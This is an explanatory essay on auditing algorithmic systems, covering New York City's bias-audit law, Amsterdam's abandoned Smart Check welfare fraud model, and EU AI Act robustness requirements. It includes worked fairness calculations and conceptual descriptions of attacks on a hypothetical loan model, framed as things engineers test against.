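The last row adds a call centre where the same tool selects 60 of 100 men and 180 of 300 women, or 60% of each. The tool selects women at a far lower rate than men at the delivery company, but at a higher rate in the combined data, where men have a ratio of 0.81. The result reverses because most of the women applied to the employer where the tool selected most applicants. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The city allows an employer to rely on pooled data if that employer contributed its own records or has never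 used the tool, even if the employers in the pool hire for different kinds of jobs. A careful engineer would calculate the ratio for each employer and type of job before combining the data.

The auditor may use test data, such as a set of invented applications, only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has not defined statistical significance for this purpose or set requirements for test data.

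### Missing labels and small groups

The auditor also needs to know each applicant's sex and race or ethnicity. Employers may not guess these from names or photographs, or use software to infer them, so an engineer usually has to add a voluntary question to the application form. Some people will leave it blank, and the auditor excludes them from the ratios and reports how many there were.

These gaps can matter a great deal. Suppose another 30 people apply to the delivery company without stating their sex, and the software selects 15 of them. If the 15 selected were all men and the rest were women, the true ratio for women would be 0.45. If the 15 selected were all women and the rest were men, the software would have selected women slightly more often than men. Neither extreme is likely, but the published ratio of 0.60 does not show this range. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025),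 in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability and demographic inclusiveness among the problems they met while building audit software for this law. The required categories also omit age and disability.

The auditor must compare sexes, racial groups and combinations of the two, such as Asian women and Hispanic men. There are 14 of these intersectional categories, and some will contain very few people. The auditor may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give its size, its selection rate and the reason for the exclusion.

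An example in New York City's rules shows how much this option can matter. Of the 2,571 applicants in the table of combined categories, 17 are Native American women, and the tool selects 7 of them. Their impact ratio of 0.789 is the only one in the example below 0.8, but the auditor could omit it because they make up well under 2% of the data. However, the ratio is weak evidence for or against bias, because it would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of these women.

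A small group can distort other groups' results too. In the city's second example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Three of the four Pacific Islander men score above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate, 75%. These four men make up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor has to include them. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the highest rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to about 0.75. An engineer should report the counts next to every ratio and combine several years of data if the tool has not changed.

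### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, much as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

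The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have concluded that theirs fell outside the definition or have sent their notices by email. An outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the rest are breaking the law, and the study's title refers to this uncertainty. When the research team wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law did not apply to them. The sample consisted largely of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses.

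Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Withholding an audit can be rational, because the largest fine for one continuing violation is about $550,000 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination suit that costs far more. Selective publication would explain well why so few published ratios were low, but the study could not prove that employers were hiding bad results.

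### The Comptroller's audit and what followed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. The city relied mainly on complaints, yet 75% of the auditors' test calls to its 311 hotline about hiring tools were misrouted and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

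City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as data, methods and the auditor's independence. The companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so neither review could have found an employer that had published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells bias audits, the department accepted 10 of 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly and to use the city's technical experts, but declined to set up a process for finding unreported violations. The lack of such a process is the largest remaining gap, because applicants rarely know whether software rejected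 them. *Null Compliance* had attributed the reliance on complaints to a lack of investigative powers, but the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the city rarely used it.

The department has since become more assertive. Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that he has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among his priorities. A team of analysts could repeat the students' search across thousands of employers and ask those without an audit what software they use.

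### Is a narrow number worth publishing?

A tool can have an excellent impact ratio and still be useless. If the delivery company selected applicants by tossing a coin, the ratio would be close to 1.00 in a large enough sample, but the company would learn nothing about who drives safely. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Bank validators have to examine this, which is called validity for intended use, but New York's auditors don't have to. The ratio also doesn't measure error rates, such as how often a tool rejects good drivers in each group.

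Burrows, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, also warns that the Trump administration is attacking legal protection against disparate impact, or practices that disadvantage a group whether or not anyone intended it. Local Law 144 depends on that protection because the city penalises only a missing audit or notice, so any penalty for a poor ratio would have to come under other laws. Weaker federal enforcement would leave more of that enforcement to private lawsuits and the city's human rights commission.

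The definition of a covered tool is a more serious weakness, because Consumer Reports' *New Research* found that companies essentially decide for themselves whether their tools meet it. If the delivery company weights the software's score at 40% and two interviews at 30% each, it needs an audit. If it weights all three equally, the score no longer outweighs the other criteria and the company can argue that it needs none, although the software may reject nearly the same people. Relying less on software does reduce the risk, but nobody outside the company can check whether an employer has done so.

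The best defence of the law is that the number it requires, though narrow, is public and can be checked. Anyone can divide the published selection rates, and the Comptroller's staff could identify problems in 32 audits because the rules specify what each summary must contain. By contrast, few outsiders will see the file that a retailer keeps under NIST's framework. *Null Compliance* criticises the law but credits it with making employers measure their tools and discuss whether they need them. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

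This defence is convincing for the audits that employers publish, and it is a reason to fix the law's scope before adding more metrics. *Null Compliance* proposes covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it, and collecting the reports in one public repository. It also suggests a minimum impact ratio. A minimum would attach consequences to the ratio, but would also make it more tempting to choose the autumn data or a convenient partner for pooling, so the city would need stricter data rules first.

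Other states have not copied the audit. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits employers from using AI with a discriminatory effect, and a Connecticut law that requires notices from October 2027. Neither law requires employers to publish a bias audit. Connecticut courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, so employers have a reason to test thoroughly and keep good records, but applicants will not see the results unless someone sues.

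## Amsterdam's ethics review of a welfare fraud model

Amsterdam's Smart Check model scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged those that might contain serious errors. The city tested the model for bias before using it and consulted the people it would score, but abandoned it after a trial of a few months. The city gave its code, documents and summary results to Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, which published their investigation in June 2025.

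### What the city wanted from the model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may pass it to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city policy adviser in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), republished from MIT Technology Review.

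The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. It wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of them, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year. People who receive too much welfare have to pay back the excess, and the city estimated that the model could keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. Officials also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal. The authorities had used an algorithm to profile parents who claimed childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

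Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people can inspect fairly easily. It learns a separate curve for each input, adds up the values and converts the total *t* into a score between 0 and 1:

*t* = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … and score = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*))

Here *b* is a starting value, *x*₁ might be an applicant's assets, and *f*₁ is the curve for assets. Such models can also include terms for pairs of inputs. Suppose an applicant starts at −0.2, gets +0.5 for assets, +0.3 for having several addresses on file and −0.2 for earlier benefits. The total is 0.4, which gives a score of 0.60. Smart Check flagged scores above 0.56, so it would flag this applicant. Without the 0.3 for addresses, the score would be 0.52 and the model would not flag the applicant. A reviewer can see that the addresses led to the flag and ask whether they should count.

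Smart Check used 15 inputs covering housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and, eventually, age. It also tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnic background. But even a suitable input can contain wrong data. Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group, gives the example of someone who was once too wealthy to qualify for a benefit but no longer is. If the authority has not updated its records, an algorithm will still use the old wealth figure to assess the applicant.

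A more basic problem was that the developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned from the judgements of the investigators whose work it was meant to improve. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective interpretation.

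### Approval from experts, objections from recipients

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. It also completed a data protection assessment, an AI impact assessment and a human rights assessment, according to *Researchworthiness*, a machine-translated entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register.

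The Participation Council disagreed. Its members, up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare policy. City staff presented Smart Check to them in late 2021 and answered their questions, but the members remained unconvinced after two more meetings. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project.

The council objected to using age as a risk factor, to the lack of democratic control, and to processing so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The last objection is harder to assess than it looks because Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which leave people in debt too. But the council was asking whether the benefits justified the intrusion, and making the model more accurate would only partly resolve that question.

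The developers removed age and some other inputs, and continued. The project manager later said the council would never have supported the project as a whole. Amsterdam's elected city council learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month the city planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the city council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

### Four ways to count wrongful flags

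To test for bias, the developers had to decide what equal treatment meant. A false positive here is an application that the model flags but that did not need investigation. The city compared the false positive share, which is the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by everyone in that group. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the original model:

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
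|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flags / everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags / everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags / people who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags / all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but not on the fourth, where a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

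The city argued that the false discovery rate mainly measures how efficiently a model finds errors. It chose the false positive share to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly across groups. The choice is defensible, but it can hide unequal treatment of people who made no mistake. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants and the model wrongly flags 10 in each, so the false positive share is 10% in both. If 80 applications in one group need no investigation but only 20 in the other, an applicant who should not be investigated has a 12.5% chance of being flagged in the first group and a 50% chance in the second.

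No choice of threshold can usually remove this conflict. If *p* is the share of a group that needs investigation, *c* is the share of those cases that the model catches, and *d* is the false discovery rate, then

false positive rate = *c* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × *d*/(1 − *d*)

The percentages in the table imply that *p* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, at least according to the people who judged the cases. If the model caught half of the cases in both groups and 40% of its flags were wrong in both, the false positive rates would still be 30% and 50%. The formula shows that an imperfect model cannot equalise all three rates when *p* differs between groups. It does not support Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another, since a model that makes fewer errors overall can narrow several gaps at once.

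### Correcting one gap and widening another

In May 2022 the developers found that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. They checked the caseworkers in the same way and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. Few organisations measure the bias of their existing process before replacing it, but without this check the developers could not have known whether the model was an improvement.

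The developers then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose that, in 100 past cases, 30 of 40 people with a non-Western nationality needed investigation, compared with 30 of 60 people with a Western one. Overall, 60% needed investigation. If nationality made no difference, the non-Western group would have 24 such cases instead of 30, so each gets a weight of 24/30, or 0.8. The group's other 10 cases each get a weight of 1.6. In the Western group, cases that needed investigation get a weight of 1.2 and the rest get 0.8. After this change, 60% of the weighted cases in both groups need investigation, so the model is less likely to use anything associated with nationality as a warning sign. This is a standard way to calculate such weights, and the city adjusted its weights in the same directions.

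On the test data, the correction worked. The false positive shares for Western and non-Western nationals became almost equal, and the city's internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But full-time parents, whom the model already flagged wrongly more often than other people, ended up further behind. A small invented example shows how this can happen:

| Applicants | Number | Wrongly flagged before | Wrongly flagged after |
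|---|---|---|---|
| Western, with children | 20 | 3 | 6 |
| Western, without children | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Non-Western, with children | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| Non-Western, without children | 80 | 15 | 8 |
| **All Western** | 100 | 10 (10%) | 14 (14%) |
| **All non-Western** | 100 | 20 (20%) | 14 (14%) |
| **All with children** | 40 | 8 (20%) | 12 (30%) |
| **All without children** | 160 | 22 (14%) | 16 (10%) |

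The gap by nationality disappears and the total number of wrongful flags falls from 30 to 28, but parents are wrongly flagged more often. This could happen if the retrained model relied less on the number of addresses and more on housing, which differs between families and single people. A team that checked only nationality would miss the increase for parents.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also objected that even if the model treated migrants fairly overall, it could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postal codes. Engineers who test such combinations soon have the same problem with small groups that New York's auditors had.

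The city already had reason to be cautious about fairness corrections. A researcher who tested several of them at the City of Amsterdam in 2020 concluded that they "don't always deliver on their promises", according to *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* by the Dutch statistics office, CBS. She found that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy depended mainly on the quality of the original data.

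### The live pilot

Amsterdam ran the pilot on real applications between April and August 2023. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) uses the city's evaluation to describe the procedure. Çapkurt is a legal scholar at Leiden University and vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, one of the bodies the city had consulted.

The application form included a notice about the algorithm and an opt-out, which nobody used. Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%. An employee reviewed each flagged application using a six-question checklist, which was meant to stop staff from simply accepting the model's answer. One question was whether the three most important data points clearly suggested a problem. The employee then sent the application to investigators or back to ordinary processing. Çapkurt found it unclear whether flagged applicants could learn why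 the system had selected them.

Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other people. Applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the city later acknowledged that its bias analysis had not looked at children. The reason for the reversal is still unclear. The high share of flags probably arose because half the cases in the training data needed investigation, and a model trained on such data tends to overestimate problems among ordinary applicants. The city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold of 0.56, but this would not necessarily have removed the bias.

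Accounts of the pilot differ on whether Smart Check worked better than caseworkers. The city's project overview on openresearch.amsterdam reports that it appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance of finding a real problem hardly changed. The accounts also differ on the trial's design. MIT Technology Review describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, making a direct comparison impossible. Without a parallel comparison, a change in the applicants between two periods could look like a change in performance, so the evidence that Smart Check outperformed the caseworkers is weak.

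The city called its bias analysis inconclusive, which conflicts less with the reporters' findings than it may seem. If half of the 408 flags were wrong, with 112 among 791 women and 92 among 791 men, women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.94 to 1.57, so the model might be much more likely to wrongly flag women, or the difference might be due to chance.

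In November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to stop, because the model risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify that risk. The same month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot, and the city council later agreed. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

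Groot Wassink's stated reason was that the city could not exclude bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. She is right. Suppose the city had decided to accept the model only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of two groups' false positive shares was below 1.25. With a false positive share of 10%, it would have needed about 1,400 applicants in each group, even if the two observed shares were equal. The pilot had 1,582 applicants in total, so the engineers could have known beforehand that it was too small to pass such a test.

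### Three formal assessments

Canada, the Netherlands and the European Union each have a formal procedure for reviewing systems like Smart Check, and US federal agencies must complete an impact assessment for high-impact AI. The requirements for engineers differ across all four.

Canadian federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, before they use a system that makes or supports administrative decisions. It has more than 100 questions about the project, the algorithm, the data, the decision and the people affected. Each answer that suggests a risk adds points, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels the system is assigned. A score of up to 25% means Level I, and a score above 75% means Level IV. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risks gets a 15% deduction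 from its risk score.

That deduction can change the department's duties. A system with a raw score of 58% is at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. With the deduction, it falls to Level II, where the system may decide alone. Both levels require peer review by at least one qualified outsider, such as an academic or a specialist contractor, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Level IV requires two such reviews. The department must publish the completed assessment and either the peer review or a summary of it.

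The Canadian system helps engineers by replacing a vague requirement for review with known duties, including testing the data for unintended bias. But the score is based on answers to a questionnaire, and nobody has to show that a model at Level II has a lower error rate than one at Level III. A department also earns points for consulting affected people regardless of their response, so it could get credit for asking a group like the Participation Council and then ignoring it.

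Amsterdam used a human rights assessment known by its Dutch initials, IAMA. Researchers at Utrecht University developed it for the interior ministry in 2021, and in 2022 the Dutch parliament asked the government to make it compulsory for algorithms that evaluate people. A team of engineers, lawyers, managers and others discusses a series of questions and records the answers, but doesn't calculate a score. The questions cover why the organisation wants an algorithm, then the data, the model and the use of its output, and finally fundamental rights. In the last part, the team must identify the rights affected, judge how serious the interference is, and consider whether the system would achieve its purpose, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the benefit justifies the interference.

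Engineers contribute most to the question of whether the system would achieve its purpose. For Smart Check, they would need to know how many wrongful investigations caseworkers cause and how many the model would prevent. The less intrusive alternative could be a clearer application form or a phone call about missing documents. IAMA puts these questions in a sensible order, but a team can still answer them after spending two years on a model, when it has a strong incentive to find the model necessary.

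Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems. The requirement also covers companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that help authorities decide who is eligible for welfare, so a city that built Smart Check today would probably have to comply.

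Article 27 requires the organisation to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. The organisation must also identify the groups the system may affect and the specific harms they could suffer, and explain how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then has to notify the supervisory authority of the results and update the assessment when the facts change. Article 27 doesn't set a maximum error rate or name a fairness measure. It also doesn't require the organisation to consult affected people, although the Act's preamble suggests involving their representatives where appropriate.

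Public bodies have more time to prepare than they expected. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July moved the rules for this category of high-risk system from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomes the survival of the assessment despite pressure to weaken it, but warns that organisations may now take a shortcut by referring to their data protection assessments. A data protection assessment of Smart Check could establish that the city stored bank details securely and had a legal basis for using them, yet barely address why mothers should face more home visits.

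In November 2025 the European Commission said, in a proposal published by the Council of the EU, that the guidance it was preparing included a template for the assessment. The template will influence what engineers have to measure. Organisations will need test data if it requires error rates by group, with sample sizes and a threshold, but many will write only a few paragraphs if all it requires is a description of risks.

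### Do assessments change designs?

There is little evidence on whether written assessments change the systems they cover. During Amsterdam's review of Smart Check, the developers removed age and other inputs after the Participation Council objected, and they retrained the model after the bias test. It is hard to credit the written assessments with either change. The developers removed the inputs because of a discussion with welfare recipients, and they retrained the model because of a measurement that a competent team could have made without filling in a form.

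Other Dutch findings suggest that written rules often have limited effect. Rekenkamer Utrecht, the city's audit office, examined Utrecht's use of algorithms and concluded in *Publiekssamenvatting Rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (2025) that staff do not always follow the city's own rules, so it is not always clear whether they do enough to reduce the risks.

An organisation can also avoid a stricter review through how it classifies a system. Çapkurt cites a 2023 report in which Amsterdam's audit office looked at algorithms for detecting illegal passenger boats, detecting illegal subletting and handling a type of benefit application. The city had decided that none of them involved profiling, and the audit office disagreed about all three. The audit office suggested that officials and suppliers might dislike the negative associations of the word "profiling". Employers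 in New York can similarly decide that the bias audit law does not cover their software.

Neither audit compared designs with and without an assessment, the comparison needed to answer the question. Organisations could make this easier by recording the design before the review, each change the reviewers asked for, and whether the developers made it. Amsterdam's public record shows why such records are needed. The city last changed its Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot ended. The entry marks the model as out of use but still lists more equal treatment and better detection among the model's advantages, and it does not give the pilot's results.

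### Success, failure or a return to biased caseworkers?

On a favourable reading, Amsterdam acted responsibly by measuring bias, trying to correct it, testing the model on a limited number of applications, and stopping when the results were poor. This is much better than the childcare scandal, in which the harm continued for years. The pilot was also necessary, because the test data had suggested that the correction worked. Still, it exposed 408 applicants to extra scrutiny, and a trial in which the model scored applications without affecting anyone could have found much of the same bias. The city had already used a similar method in 2022, when experts reviewed flagged applications without consequences for the applicants.

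De Zwart sees the case as a failure of this whole approach. In his view, the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and "continued with something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He questions whether a government may use data on people's past behaviour to predict what they will do. IJmker argues that the city never settled which kinds of profiling it considered justified, a political question that a checklist cannot answer. The dates support this criticism. The Participation Council called for the project to end in March 2022, but elected politicians did not get a real chance to discuss it until a year later, when the pilot was about to begin.

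Asking earlier might not have led to a refusal. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, accepts profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions, while Amnesty International opposes it. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, thinks it is almost impossible to completely prevent discrimination in algorithms, but finds it hard to say whether governments should therefore stop using them to detect fraud. An early vote would at least have let the city council compare Smart Check with other ways to spend the money, such as hiring more staff to talk to applicants. De Zwart suggested instead an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

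The strongest objection to stopping comes from Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the project, who notes that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethics consultant, asks why AI systems should have to meet a higher standard than people. One reason is that a model applies the same error to every application, while caseworkers differ and can sometimes be persuaded. But the objection is hard to dismiss, because a woman wrongly sent to the investigators is no better off if a caseworker selected her. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always held that view.

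Caseworkers' bias is a reason to correct their work, but it does not show that Smart Check was the right correction. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, which it had postponed several times by June 2025. The city could apply the same error measures to caseworkers every year. It could also have experts review a small random sample of unflagged applications, without consequences for the applicants, to find out which errors caseworkers miss. These checks would be useful even without a model, and they would give any future model better training data than 3,400 investigations of people who were already under suspicion.

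## Robustness testing under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules

A welfare model like Amsterdam's would probably be a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. The Act requires a rights assessment (Article 27) and tests of whether such a system keeps working when its inputs are faulty, unusual or hostile (Articles 9 and 15). The testing requirements apply from December 2027 at the earliest, and most of the European standards that should turn them into specific tests are unfinished.

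### Which systems are high-risk

Whether a stand-alone system is high-risk depends on what people use it for. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* gives the examples of scoring exams, sorting CVs, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. Other systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under EU safety law. The bleed detector, sold in Europe as a medical device, would probably qualify this way.

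*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that shortens the wait for a lift does not qualify, unless a fault in it could make the lift move with its doors open. The regulation also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

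A company may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though the system's use is on the high-risk list. It must then document that conclusion and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a simpler form, according to the law firm Cooley. They were right to keep it, because registration gives European authorities a list to check, which New York City lacks for its bias audit law.

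### What Articles 9 and 15 require

Under Article 9, a company that sells the loan model to banks in the EU must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and keep updating this analysis after release. It must also test the model before selling it. The European Commission's *Article 9* page, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, calls for testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

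A probabilistic threshold limits how often something may go wrong. The company could decide that its system may approve at most 10% of bad loans sought by coached applicants. Article 9 contains no such number. It requires only that someone judge the remaining risk acceptable, and for most stand-alone systems the company makes that judgement itself. Only biometric stand-alone systems can currently require an outside assessor.

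Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The company must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with a backup. If the system keeps learning after release, the company must also control feedback loops. For example, a loan model that learns only from the people it approves may never get data showing that it wrongly refuses a whole group.

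Machine-learning engineers usually count resistance to attack as part of robustness, but Article 15 covers attacks by outsiders under cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, separate adversarial from non-adversarial robustness and identify legal shortcomings in these provisions. If a company's security team tests adversarial robustness and its data scientists test non-adversarial robustness, both should test the same version of the system, because a change that helps it handle noisy data can make it easier to attack.

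The 2026 amendments left the wording of both articles unchanged but added a cross-reference to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. A high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. An engineer should still test the model itself, since a review of passwords, software updates and network access would not reveal that a few altered entries can get a bad loan approved.

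### Four kinds of attack

Article 15 names four kinds of attack, along with "model flaws", which it does not define. Sorted by stage, as in NIST's draft taxonomy, they could affect the loan model as follows:

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | Adds or alters training records | A broker repays 50 small loans under an invented employer's name, so that the model learns to trust that employer |
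| Model poisoning | Training, through a ready-made component | Tampers with a model that the developers build on | A downloaded payslip reader doubles the salary whenever a certain logo is on the page |
| Adversarial example, or evasion | Use | Changes an input to cause a mistake | An applicant adjusts a few entries until the model approves |
| Confidentiality attack | Use | Extracts information about the model or its training data | A stranger finds out whether a neighbour's loan was in the training data |

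Each attack needs a different test. For data poisoning, engineers can train one copy of the model on clean data and another with 50 planted records added, then compare the two models' outputs for applicants from the invented employer. For the confidentiality attack, they can take 500 people from the training data and 500 others, and use the model's outputs to judge which group each person came from. Random guessing would be right half the time. If the testers are right 53% of the time, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 56%, so the test is inconclusive. A rate of 70% would show a clear leak.

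The company must take measures against these attacks "where appropriate". It could reasonably do little about data poisoning if outsiders cannot influence the training data, but it should record that reason.

### Robust accuracy in a linear model

Accuracy is the share of test cases a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the worst allowed change to each input. The tester must first define the allowed changes, often as a maximum change ε (epsilon) to each feature, meaning each number in the input.

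A linear classifier is the easiest case because the worst change can be calculated exactly. Suppose a simplified loan model uses only income, debt and savings, each converted to a common scale:

score = 2 × income − 1 × debt + 1 × savings + constant

The model approves applicants who score above zero. An applicant who would default scores −0.5, so the model correctly refuses the loan. If the applicant can change each entry by up to 0.15, the most effective strategy is to overstate income and savings and understate debt, which raises the score by 0.15 × 2 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.6. The new score is 0.1, so the model approves the loan.

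In general, changing feature *i* by at most ε can lower the margin by at most ε|*w*ᵢ|, where *w*ᵢ is its weight. An attacker can choose the direction of every change, so the losses add up:

largest loss of margin = ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

The absolute values of the weights (2, −1 and 1) add up to 4, so the applicant's margin of 0.5 can withstand any ε below 0.5/4, or 0.125.

The same calculation gives the robust accuracy of a whole test set. A negative margin means a wrong decision, so a model with margins of 1.4, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and −0.2 for five applicants has an accuracy of 80%. Subtracting 0.6 from each margin leaves three positive, so its robust accuracy at ε = 0.15 is 60%.

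Random changes would make the model look much more robust. If a tester moved each of the first applicant's entries by a random amount between −0.15 and 0.15, the model would approve the loan only about 3 times in 1,000.

### Deciding which changes to allow

Robustness can depend as much on the allowed changes as on the model. If the bank gets debt figures directly from a credit bureau, the applicant can alter only income and savings. The largest gain is then 0.15 × 3, or 0.45, and the model still refuses the loan, so the system is more robust without any retraining.

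*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". An engineer has to name both the performance that should stay stable and the changes it should withstand. The paper compares studies of two medical image classifiers. One classifier detected kidney cancer in tissue images, where deliberate manipulation was a plausible risk, so the researchers tested it against six attack methods at three strengths each. The other detected signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its researchers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and also tested it on American ones, to see whether it still worked for a different population.

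Both studies used the same measure of how well a model separates sick from healthy patients, and compared it before and after the change. Neither test can replace the other, because a classifier may resist manipulated pixels but fail on another country's patients, or the reverse. A hospital needs to know which kind of change a classifier withstands, so it is not enough for a company to report only that the classifier is "robust".

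### From linear models to neural networks

Images give an attacker many more features to change. In a linear model with 10,000 pixels and weights of 0.01 or −0.01, the absolute weights add up to 100, so changing every pixel by 0.02 in the worst direction moves the score by 2. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.02. The attack therefore moves the score about 100 times as far, although a person might see no difference between the two images.

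Near any particular image, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear model, although no single set of weights maps pixels to the answer for every image. The gradient at that image gives the slope of the score with respect to each pixel, which a tester can use to estimate the effect of a small change. The simplest gradient-based attack changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction reduces the margin.

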